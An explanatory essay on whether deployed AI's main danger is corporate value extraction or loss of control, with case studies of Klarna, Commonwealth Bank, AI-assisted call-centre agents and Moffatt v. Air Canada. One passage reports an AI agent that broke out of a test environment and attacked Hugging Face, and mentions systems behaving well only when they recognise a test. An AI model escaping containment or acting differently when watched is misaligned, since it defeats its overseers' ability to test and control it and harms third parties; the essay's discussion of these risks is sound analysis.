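# Value extraction or superintelligence: which danger deployed AI poses

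## Two forecasts of harm from AI

On 10 April 2026 the McGill Institute for the Study of Canada held a public discussion in Montreal about artificial intelligence (AI) and attempts to regulate it. Two of the speakers, Cory Doctorow and Yoshua Bengio, disagreed about what to fear from AI. Doctorow is a writer and activist best known for a book on why internet platforms get worse. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the methods behind today's AI and now runs LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safe systems. McGill University's event notice, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also lists the filmmaker and writer Astra Taylor as a panellist and the radio host Nahlah Ayed as moderator. Metacast's *Will AI save us or damn us?* (2026) lists the 54-minute recording, released eleven days after the event.

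Doctorow wrote about the evening the following week in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, on his blog Pluralistic. He fears that salesmen will persuade employers to replace their staff with AI that cannot do the job. He then expects the AI companies to go bankrupt and their chatbots to disappear, leaving nobody who can do the work. He expects the crash to lead to austerity and then fascism.

Bengio fears machines that are more capable than people and that nobody knows how to control. He told CBS News late in 2026 that companies do not know how to keep their systems from harming people, and that the risk grows as the systems become more capable (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he described the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" and said that the shutdown of a banking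 system would also be very serious.

Many other people hold one of these views. Some critics of the technology industry think the danger comes from ordinary automated systems, such as customer-service bots and insurance algorithms, which make services worse and move money from customers and workers to companies. Other people, including many who build AI, think future systems could escape human control and that this danger is larger, whatever companies do today. The camps overlap despite their quarrels. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, wants to make sure that no single corporation or government can abuse powerful AI, and Doctorow finds "kindred spirits" among some of the people he calls doomers. Both men also compare corporations with AI. Doctorow describes corporations as artificial lifeforms that have slipped human control, and Zuckerman (2026),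 in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, quotes Bengio comparing current AI to a "sociopathic corporation".

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, though definitions vary. Bengio sets the bar higher, at a system that matches or exceeds a human expert on basically any task that needs no physical action. Another definition requires one system that can perform every economically valuable task. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out the problem with this definition in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute: once machines take over a task, its price drops and people move to other work, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing. Two people who argue about whether AGI is near may therefore mean different things by the term. The writer Adam Becker told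 a festival audience that AGI is a science-fiction myth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI Bubble* (2026).

Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The definition doesn't require the system to be conscious or to "really" think. Bengio regards both questions as irrelevant because the danger depends on what a system can achieve and what goals it has.

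Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. A chatbot that insults a customer does not meet this definition, because the company can switch it off. A patient who cannot overturn a decision made by an insurer's algorithm does not control the algorithm, but the insurer does, so the patient lacks power over the insurer. A system would not have to be superintelligent to meet the definition. One of middling ability could meet it if it had spread to enough computers or if enough of the economy had come to depend on it.

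### Who gains and who loses

The other fear, that AI moves money from customers and workers to companies, needs a way of counting. A simple one adds up the changes for everybody a new system affects:

total change = change for the firm + change for customers + change for workers + change for third parties

Each change is the difference between people's position with the system and their position without it. Third parties are those who neither buy from the firm nor work for it, such as newspapers. Zuckerman writes that more than two thirds of Google searches now end without a click, partly because an AI summary has already answered the question. The reader saves time, but the newspaper that did the reporting loses a visit.

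Suppose a telephone company installs a chatbot in its call centre to answer simple questions at night. The company saves $3 million a year. Customers who used to wait until morning gain a benefit worth $4 million a year, and staff gain one worth $1 million because they work fewer nights for the same pay. A public advice line also gains $1 million a year because it used to take calls from customers who couldn't reach the company at night. Everyone is better off, and the total gain is $9 million a year.

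Suppose instead that the chatbot stops mentioning a refund that customers are entitled to. The company keeps 3 and the customers lose 3. This only transfers money, so the total is zero.

Suppose instead the company dismisses most of its agents and has the chatbot answer every call, though it cannot solve the callers' problems. The company saves 5 in wages and spends 1 on the software, a gain of 4. The former agents lose those 5 and earn 3 in other jobs, a loss of 2. Customers lose 5 in wasted hours and unrepaired faults, and the advice line, busy again, loses 1. Overall, the company gains 4 and everyone else loses 8, for a total of −4. If the chatbot did solve the problems, the same dismissals might look like the bottom row of the table.

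| Change | Firm | Customers | Workers | Third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night chatbot | +3 | +4 | +1 | +1 | +9 |
| Hidden refund | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissals, chatbot fails | +4 | −5 | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| Dismissals, chatbot works | +4 | +3 | −2 | 0 | +5 |

A change creates value when the gains to everyone affected exceed the losses, as they clearly do with the night chatbot. A company extracts value when its gain comes from losses to customers, workers or third parties, as with the hidden refund and the chatbot that fails. The working chatbot that replaces agents both creates and extracts value, because the total rises by 5 but the company's gain includes 2 that its former agents never get back. A critic who points to the dismissed agents and a manager who points to the total can therefore both be right.

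The sum has weaknesses. It counts a dollar the same whoever holds it, so the hidden refund comes to zero even if the customers are poor and the shareholders rich. It also depends heavily on when the study is done. Harvard Gazette's *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (2026) summarises the sequence Doctorow calls "enshittification", in which a platform lures users in with promises, betrays them to benefit its business clients, and then betrays those clients for its own profit. A study done in the early years of such a platform would correctly find a substantial gain for customers in those years.

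Some losses don't appear in financial records. In the introduction to *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), which Macmillan has put online, Doctorow compares two freelance writers. One had to fill most of a 64-page summer supplement, used a chatbot, and put his name to a reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. The other, Doctorow himself, ran thirty or forty hours of podcasts through a transcription program to find a quotation he half remembered, and was delighted. Doctorow calls a person helped by a machine a centaur, and a person who has to serve a machine a reverse centaur. He advises asking whom a gadget does things for and whom it does them to, which is close to asking for each group's gains and losses to be listed separately. Payroll records would still miss the first writer's worst loss, which was being blamed for errors that his assignment had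 made nearly certain.

### Four claims that need separating

People who call superintelligence a distraction from corporate abuse usually assert several things in one breath:

- Value extraction through AI is widespread.
- Extraction will be the main harm that AI does.
- Superintelligence is not coming, or would not be dangerous if it came.
- Attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

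Doctorow comes close to holding all four. He says that worrying about intelligent machines is "at best a distraction". Even his forecast does not fit the list perfectly, because extraction requires a company that gains, and the crash he predicts would bankrupt the AI companies along with everybody else.

Each claim can be true while the other three are false. For example, insurers, airlines and telephone companies could all use AI to extract value from their customers, and some years later a laboratory could build a superintelligent system and lose control of it, even though legislators were able to work on both problems the whole time. The claim that extraction is widespread would then be true, and the other three would be false.

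If superintelligence arrives and is dangerous, but engineers manage with great effort to keep it in check and AI otherwise does mostly good, a few extractive industries might account for most of the harm that happens, even though extraction is rare. The "main" danger can mean the harm people should expect to see or the harm that most deserves their effort now, and these differ when one harm is unlikely but enormous. Someone who gives loss of control a one-in-twenty chance should expect extraction or some other familiar harm to dominate, but may still reasonably work mostly on loss of control.

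Even if superintelligence is a fantasy, extraction may not be the thing to fear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI, proposed at a Montreal conference in October 2026 that people think less about P(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, and more about "P(dystopia)". Zuckerman reports that Marcus means governments using AI surveillance to stay in power, which benefits a state rather than a company. Zuckerman describes another harm that hardly counts as extraction. Researchers at McGill who audited AI systems on a Quebec vote found that 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from one amateur's error-filled website. Many reputable news organisations block the programs that collect text for AI, so the systems use whatever sources remain open. Voters got bad advice, but it is hard to see which company profited from the errors.

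The claim about superintelligence combines two claims, that such a system is coming and that it would be dangerous. The first is about engineering, while the second is about the system's goals and the means people would have to restrain it. A person can be confident about one and have no idea about the other.

The claim that the two dangers compete for attention is about newspapers, legislatures and funders. It could be true even if extraction were rare and superintelligence close, and it would then be a reason to talk less about extraction. Bengio writes that people have asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risk because it crowds out discussion of existing human rights abuses, and that he refused. Some critics think somebody benefits from this crowding out. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and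 themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Doctorow's book borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel for criticism that relies on a company's boasts and spreads them. These accounts may well describe much of what companies publish, but they don't settle whether superintelligence is coming, since people can profit from true warnings as well as false ones.

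### The normal technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fear of superintelligence without accepting that AI leads to dystopia. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expect large effects over decades, because firms, laws and habits change slowly even when the methods improve fast. Electric motors did not show up in factory productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The AI figures are old now, but the argument depends on the gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it, which can persist while use grows. In their view, people stay in control, and the harms resemble those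 of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They have since applied the position to law, software engineering and AI research, in essays up to August 2026 listed in *At a glance*. Somebody who holds it can agree with Doctorow about a particular warehouse or insurer and still think that courts, unions and regulators will respond roughly as they did to earlier machines.

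### What deployed systems can show

A single insurer's wrongful denials prove that extraction happens, but proving that it is widespread takes a sample of firms. The famous cases are a bad sample because chatbots that work don't lead to lawsuits. Companies also have good reason to publish their own gains, such as wages saved or calls handled, and little reason to publish the effects on customers. The more useful evidence covers what companies leave out: how many customers had to call again, how many refusals were reversed in court or on appeal, how many people driverless cars injured per mile compared with human drivers, and what dismissed workers earned a year later.

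Such evidence can provide only half of what is needed to judge whether extraction will be the main harm. It can show how large the losses are and whether competitors and regulators reduce them or let them grow. There is no comparable evidence of damage from superintelligent systems, because no such systems exist.

Deployed systems are weak evidence of whether superintelligence is coming. A chatbot that mishandles a refund shows what one product could not do in one year at the price its owner chose to pay, and a better system may already exist in a laboratory. Impressive results can also mislead. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this revealed little about its ability to practise law.

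Evidence about whether a system acted against its instructions, and whether people could stop it, bears more directly on the danger, but people interpret this evidence in opposite ways. In July 2026 an agent (a program that takes actions on its own) running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the moment at which technology outruns human ability. A University of Sydney commentary described the incident as a gross security failure at OpenAI and no sign of an emerging superintelligence. Bengio told CBS News that the incident had made him expect serious trouble sooner.

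Good behaviour is ambiguous too. People may be able to stop today's agents only because the agents are too weak to prevent it. If so, their good behaviour would be little evidence of how stronger systems will behave. Bengio adds that systems which recognise a test tend to behave well during it. But if no observation of present systems could lower the fear of losing control, none should raise it either, including the July break-in. People who fear loss of control should therefore say what they expect to see along the way, such as systems that evade monitoring more often or take longer to shut down. Doubters should likewise say what they expect to see if they are right.

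Most of the evidence on attention is in legislatures' calendars and regulators' budgets, not in the AI systems themselves. But if an agency left a harm from a deployed system unaddressed for years, investigators can ask whether debate about superintelligence contributed to the inaction or whether the agency lacked the staff or legal power to act.

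## Klarna and the replacement of customer-service staff

Klarna is a Swedish payments company and bank that lets shoppers pay for purchases a few weeks later or in instalments. Many of them contact it with simple questions, such as whether a payment has gone through. Its founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in 2023 that he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

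### The claims of February 2024

On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced results from the first month of a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished their errands in less than 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year. All these figures come from Klarna. OpenAI repeated several of them on its website, but it supplied the technology and so is not an independent source.

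The 700 agents of 2024 are an estimate of how many people the assistant's chats would have occupied, though many people took the number for a count of dismissals. Klarna had laid off 700 employees in 2022, before the assistant existed, and TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* stated in its headline that the two numbers were unrelated. The estimate is hard to reproduce. At 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, which leaves about three minutes for each of 2.3 million chats, while Klarna put the old resolution time at 11 minutes. The estimate could still be right, because agents often handle several chats at once and many of the assistant's conversations may have been trivial, but slightly different assumptions would change it by hundreds of agents.

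Klarna used outsourced agents, so most of the people whose work the assistant took over were employed by other companies. Shares in Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, fell steeply after the announcement. Klarna's figures are not enough to add up everyone's gains and losses, because they omit how many agents lost work and what they earned afterwards.

It is also hard to tell from these figures how customers were affected. Klarna's two thirds is close to a deflection rate, which is the share of customer contacts that end before reaching a human agent, whether or not the problem was solved. The two-minute average is ambiguous too, because customers who give up quickly lower it as much as those who get quick answers. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence that the assistant solved problems, since people with an unsolved problem tend to come back, but some don't, and that also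 lowers the repeat rate.

### The return to human agents

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna had stopped hiring for more than a year. He now wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him calling investment in human support "the way of the future for us". Fortune (2025) treated the interview as a reversal and mentioned an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return.

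The new recruitment began with a pilot of two agents, the Ukrainian outlet Mezha reported in *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*. They worked remotely and logged in when needed, much as Uber drivers do, and Klarna planned to add students, people in rural areas and keen users of its own app. Later that month Siemiatkowski said the company was not giving up AI in customer service, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He has since compared AI service to factory-made furniture. According to CX Dive, he expects it to be "the cheap customer service" that everyone gets, while customers come to value human contact as buyers came to value artisan furniture.

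By November 2025 the assistant was doing more work than before. Siemiatkowski said it did the job of over 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025). If the $60 million is the total since the launch, it averages about $33 million a year, less than the $40 million Klarna had forecast for 2024. If it is an annual figure, it is 50% above that forecast.

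Klarna was seeking investors when it made both the boast of 2024 and the admission of 2025, ahead of listing its shares in New York in September 2025. The admission deserves more weight, because a chief executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own service. It may not contradict the satisfaction scores, because simple questions dominate the average. An assistant that answered them well could match human agents overall while failing customers with a disputed charge or a stolen card.

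Klarna's own workforce shrank over the same years, from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030, mostly because Klarna does not replace people who leave, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Klarna's results for the end of 2025 reported that revenue had grown 104% since the end of 2022 while operating expenses had fallen 8%. Some of the savings went to the people who stayed. CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* reports Siemiatkowski's figure of a 60% rise in average pay since 2022. Part of that rise may come from cutting lower-paid jobs, which increases average pay even if nobody gets a raise.

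Klarna's accounts for 2026 show a modest fall in service costs relative to purchases. In the third quarter, Klarna (2026) spent $54 million on customer service and operations, against $53 million a year earlier, while the value of purchases on its network grew 10% to $36.1 billion. These costs fell from $1.62 to about $1.50 for every $1,000 of purchases. In the second quarter, the same costs grew 14% and purchases 18%, according to Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Neither announcement gives a new figure for the assistant, and these costs cover more than customer service. The assistant was also already in use in 2025, so comparing the two years can't show what its introduction saved.

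Klarna only partly fits Doctorow's prediction that salesmen will persuade employers to replace staff with AI that cannot do the job. The assistant can evidently do a large part of the job, since Klarna kept giving it more work after admitting the fault. Klarna may still have extracted value from the customers it served badly and the agents it no longer needed, but nobody has published figures showing how much.

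### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, reversed itself more plainly. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to keep up. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were not redundant, and let the 45 people keep them.

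The bank relied on a count of calls, which the staff who answered them could contradict within weeks. They could take their evidence to a union and a tribunal. A contractor's agent in another country who sees the same problem has a much harder time getting the client to listen. The bank is a clearer example than Klarna of a firm that believed in a replacement before it worked, although the mistake involved only 45 jobs and lasted about a month.

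### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers but barely raises productivity. Their reasoning explains how a machine can be good enough for a firm to buy and still leave most people no better off.

When a machine takes over a task, the employer needs fewer people to produce the same amount. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this fall in the demand for labour the displacement effect. The machine also makes production cheaper, so the firm may cut its prices, sell more and need extra staff for the work that machines have not taken over. Its customers and owners may also spend the savings elsewhere and create jobs there. This rise in the demand for labour is the productivity effect. The displacement effect depends on how many tasks the machine takes over, while the productivity effect depends on how much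 cheaper or better the machine is than the people who did them.

Suppose a company pays its agents $6 in wages for each contact, and an equally good bot costs $5.50. The company switches to save 50 cents. Over a million contacts, the agents lose $6 million in wages. If they find other work that pays $4 million, they are $2 million worse off, while everyone else together gains only $0.5 million. If the bot instead costs 50 cents per contact, the agents still lose $2 million, but the company saves $5.5 million, which can pay for lower prices or new jobs. Automation can therefore do more harm overall when it saves less money.

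The company buys the $5.50 bot anyway because the agents' $2 million loss does not appear in its accounts. If every agent could immediately get another job at the same pay, there would be no loss and no problem. Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that technology can also help workers by creating new tasks for them, but a bot that only answers the telephone at slightly lower cost creates few.

### A million contacts

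Replacing customer-service staff with a bot can be so-so automation, even though the bot is usually much cheaper, because it may solve fewer problems. As an invented example, suppose there are again a million contacts, and a person costs $6 a contact and solves 90% of problems, while a bot costs $0.50 and solves 65%.

| Arrangement | Cost to the firm | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
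| Person answers | $6.0 million | 900,000 | $6.67 |
| Bot only | $0.5 million | 650,000 | $0.77 |
| Bot first, then a person | $2.6 million | 900,000 | $2.89 |

If the firm switches from people to the bot, it saves $5.5 million, and 250,000 more problems stay unsolved. Leaving the agents' losses aside, the total falls if an unsolved problem costs a customer more than $5.5 million ÷ 250,000, or $22. In general:

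break-even loss per unsolved problem = saving per contact ÷ drop in the share of problems solved

If the agents lose $2 million, as in the earlier example, only $3.5 million of the saving is left to offset the customers' losses, and the break-even falls to $14. The bot's quality matters even more. A bot that solves 80% of problems leaves 100,000 more unsolved, and each would have to cost the customer $55 before the total fell.

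An hour on hold and a second afternoon spent on the same fault could easily cost a customer $22. That figure excludes any late fee that the firm charged by mistake and never refunds, because the fee, like the hidden refund, only transfers money from the customer to the firm. By the firm's own measure, the cost per solved problem, the switch looks like a clear success, with a fall from $6.67 to $0.77. Automation of this kind looks so-so, or worse, only when customers' losses are also counted.

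The last row of the table shows a third arrangement, in which the bot tries first and passes its 350,000 failures to people at $6 each. If those people solve 250,000 of them, customers end up with as many solved problems as before, and the firm still saves $3.4 million. Refusing to pass the failures on saves a further $2.1 million but leaves those 250,000 problems unsolved, which raises the total only if an unsolved problem costs the customer less than $8.40. Most of the gain thus comes from letting the bot answer easy questions, while customers are harmed mostly when they can't reach a person after it fails. In a survey by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, 87% of customers called the option of a human agent essential, and Klarna's promise that there will always be a person is a promise of this third arrangement. It still has drawbacks, since customers may have to get through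 the bot first and agents receive only the hard cases, from people who are already annoyed.

### Agents with an assistant

A company can also give the AI to its agents instead of its customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a large American software company that did this. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses in chats that lasted 40 minutes on average. The tool, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, used the text of each chat to suggest replies and links to the company's manuals. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could edit or ignore. When the tool had too little training data for a problem, it made no suggestions.

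The company could not give everyone the tool at once. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour session, only two people taught the sessions, and managers sent members of the same team at different times so that someone was left to answer customers. In October 2020 about 5% of the agents in an average team had access, and by January 2021 about 70% did. This staggered rollout allowed the economists to compare an agent who had just received the tool with agents who were still waiting for it. Their data covered 5,172 agents and 3 million chats, including 1.2 million chats by the 1,636 agents who had the tool. In words, their equation is:

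problems solved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of experience + β × access to the tool + error

The terms for the agent, the month and experience remove differences unrelated to the tool, such as a rush of questions in tax season, so β measures the effect of access. The method assumes that agents with and without the tool would otherwise have followed the same trend. Agents who received the tool solved 2.0 problems an hour before it and 2.5 after it, a raw increase of 25%, but after these adjustments the estimated effect of the tool was 15%. That estimate is from the version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Their first draft, whose abstract they posted in April 2023, gave 14% overall and 34% for novices, and people still quote those numbers.

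Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents worked slightly faster, but their chats got slightly worse. Some of the benefit seems to have come from learning, because agents who had used the tool still performed above their old level when it was down.

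Customers wrote more politely to agents who had the tool, and they asked for a manager less often. Their survey ratings hardly differed in the raw data, so they probably got faster help of about the same quality. Fewer agents quit, mainly among the newer ones. In this case the firm, its customers and its less experienced workers all seem to have benefited.

Doctorow distinguishes the centaur, whom a machine helps, from the reverse centaur, who serves a machine, by who decides how to use the machine. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, he writes that centaurs use AI only as far as it is useful and otherwise throw it away. The man who put his name to the reading list of nonexistent books had too much work to have that choice. Doctorow calls him an "accountability sink", a phrase from the writer Dan Davies, because his real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

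The software company's agents were centaurs by this test. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth only 18%, as one would expect of people who can choose. But the software does not guarantee that choice. An employer could dismiss half the team, double the hourly target and keep each agent's name on every reply. The remaining agents would then have no time to check the suggestions but would still answer for the errors. Even at the software company, bonuses for speed and solved problems made up an estimated 20% to 40% of pay, and the best agents followed the tool more over time although it made their chats slightly worse.

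A tool that helps each agent can also lead a firm to employ fewer of them. If every agent solves 15% more problems an hour, the firm can answer the same chats with 13% fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total employment, so they could not tell whether the firm cut jobs. They also did not find that the best agents gained much, even though the system had learned from those agents' chats, and they ask whether employers should pay for such data. Newer models can handle more of these conversations alone than the tool they studied, which makes replacing agents more tempting than it was in 2020.

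### Whether poor returns correct bad automation

If bad automation loses money, one might expect firms to abandon it voluntarily. Some evidence suggests that a lot of it does lose money. Gartner surveyed 1,303 senior leaders across industries between January and April 2026. Those in charge of customer service had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, the highest share of the ten business functions surveyed, but only 24% of them showed positive financial returns across their uses of it. In Gartner's analysis of 432 uses of AI in customer service, reported by CX Dive, about a quarter paid off, another quarter lost money and 11% broke even. Managers didn't know the financial result for 42%.

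Some firms have reversed their decision to replace staff with AI, including Commonwealth Bank within weeks and Klarna, partly, after a year. In an earlier forecast, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations that expected AI to shrink their service staff significantly would have dropped the plan. Commonwealth Bank and Klarna could still find people to do the work, which is weak evidence against Doctorow's fear that the skills will have disappeared by the time anyone wants them back. It is weak because there were only two reversals, both within a couple of years, and Doctorow has in mind a collapse of the whole industry.

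In a survey of 199 service leaders in April and May 2026, Gartner found that spending on AI had risen 38% while service budgets as a whole had grown 2%. If AI began at the median 12% of the budget, spending on everything else had to fall by about 3%. Managers aren't always free to wait for proof that AI works. In October 2025, 91% of the service leaders Gartner asked reported pressure from their executives to adopt it. Gartner found that by April 2026, 31% had laid off front-line staff because of AI or planned to, and 63% were letting staff numbers fall as people left.

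Continuing to spend after a bad year can be reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electric motors suggests that returns come late, after firms have reorganised work around the tool. The models are also improving quickly, so a manager who gives up in 2026 may abandon a product that would work in 2027. But executives can say this about any failing project, so it would help if they set a date and a repeat-contact rate at which they would stop.

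A more basic problem with relying on returns is that they cover only the firm's own gains and losses. The bot in the table that solves 65% of problems shows a high return however much customers lose on the problems it leaves unsolved, and a bot that customers love may show a loss. Poor returns can eliminate automation that is bad for firms, but they will eliminate automation that is bad for customers only if the customers' losses also reduce the firm's returns.

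Repeat calls were one way that service failures used to cost the firm money. Each repeat call costs $6 when a person answers but only 50 cents when the bot does. If all 350,000 people the bot failed called it again, the firm would pay $175,000, which is too little to matter much to a company that has just saved $5.5 million. Customers can also look for help elsewhere. Gartner found that customers are about three times as likely to use an outside AI tool for a service problem as the company's own chatbot, according to IT-Online. This may reduce the return on the chatbot, but a telephone company also avoids a call when a customer asks ChatGPT how to fix a router.

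The remaining check on a company is that its customers can leave, and lock-in weakens this check by making it harder to leave. In Pluralistic's *Model collapse*, Doctorow agrees with the data scientist Lauren Leek that the strongest discipline on a feed that has trapped its users is "the credible ability to leave it". The same applies to customer service. Klarna's customers can leave fairly easily, since their average balance is $124, a typical debt lasts about 40 days, and they can pay by card at the next checkout. Siemiatkowski cited the company's brand as his reason for bringing back human staff, as one would expect of a firm whose customers choose it anew with each purchase.

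People with a mortgage, a two-year phone contract or an insurer chosen by their employer find it harder to switch companies. Customers may also stay because every competitor has installed a similar bot, or because they don't find out how bad the service is until they need it. If lock-in lets companies keep bad automation, repeat contacts and complaints should stay high for longest in the businesses that are hardest to leave. Regulators could check this by requiring companies to publish both numbers.

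## Air Canada's chatbot and the customer's access to a person

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow customers to claim the reduced rate after the trip.

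Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the refund on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative, who had received a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still couldn't agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims quickly and without much formality.

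### Why the airline lost

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers's, though people often quote it as the airline's.) He answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that a company is responsible for everything on its website,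 whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had given no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms as well, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

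Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. Rivers seems to have made two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. By his own figures, the tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares comes to $464.23, not $474.23.

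Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt's conversation was almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the program was probably an older type that gives prewritten answers, although many people cite the case as an example of AI making things up. The legal point is the same either way. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow its decision, but it is hard to think of a good argument for the airline's position.

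### Why most misled customers get nothing

The decision told Air Canada to pay one person. Anyone else who had received the same advice and lost money had to bring a separate claim. Whether a company loses by such an error therefore depends heavily on how many people claim:

company's average payout per misled customer = share who claim and win × award

If the chatbot had cost 1,000 customers $650.88 each, and 20 of them had claimed and won as Moffatt did, Air Canada would have kept about $651,000 and paid out about $16,000. At these amounts, the airline would lose money on the error only if more than 80% of the misled customers won a claim ($650.88 ÷ $812.02). This leaves out staff time and bad publicity, which may well have cost the airline more than Moffatt's award. But newspapers around the world won't report every small claim.

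The share who claim is surely far below 80%. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports a survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, in which only 29% told the company about a bad experience and 30% told nobody. Most bad experiences cost less than $650, so more people would presumably complain about a loss like Moffatt's, but complaining to the company is much easier than going to a tribunal. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision after applying for the refund. Moffatt also had a screenshot, which a caller misled by a voice bot would not have.

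Liability for false statements also doesn't help customers whom a bot never misinforms. A bot that asks the same question four times and then ends the call has made no false statement, but the customer may have lost an hour and failed to get a repair.

### What customers say about AI service

Nearly one in five people in the Qualtrics survey who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. The other four in five or so saw some benefit, though it may have been small. Home of Direct Commerce's *AI cynicism threatens loyalty* cites Qualtrics data showing that only 35% of people worldwide say AI support solves their problem.

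Pega's *Consumers Demand More from AI-Powered Customer Service, Says Research* (2026) reports worse results. The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,748 British and American adults for Pega, a software firm, in November 2025. Of these, 46% said they rarely or never got a successful outcome from AI service, while 77% said they always or often did better when they dealt only with a human. ITPro's *Your customers aren't keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced* mentions a survey by the software company Gladly and Wakefield Research in which 88% of customers had their issue resolved. Gladly's figure includes problems that a person solved after the AI passed them on, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 22% of Gladly's respondents said the experience made them prefer the company.

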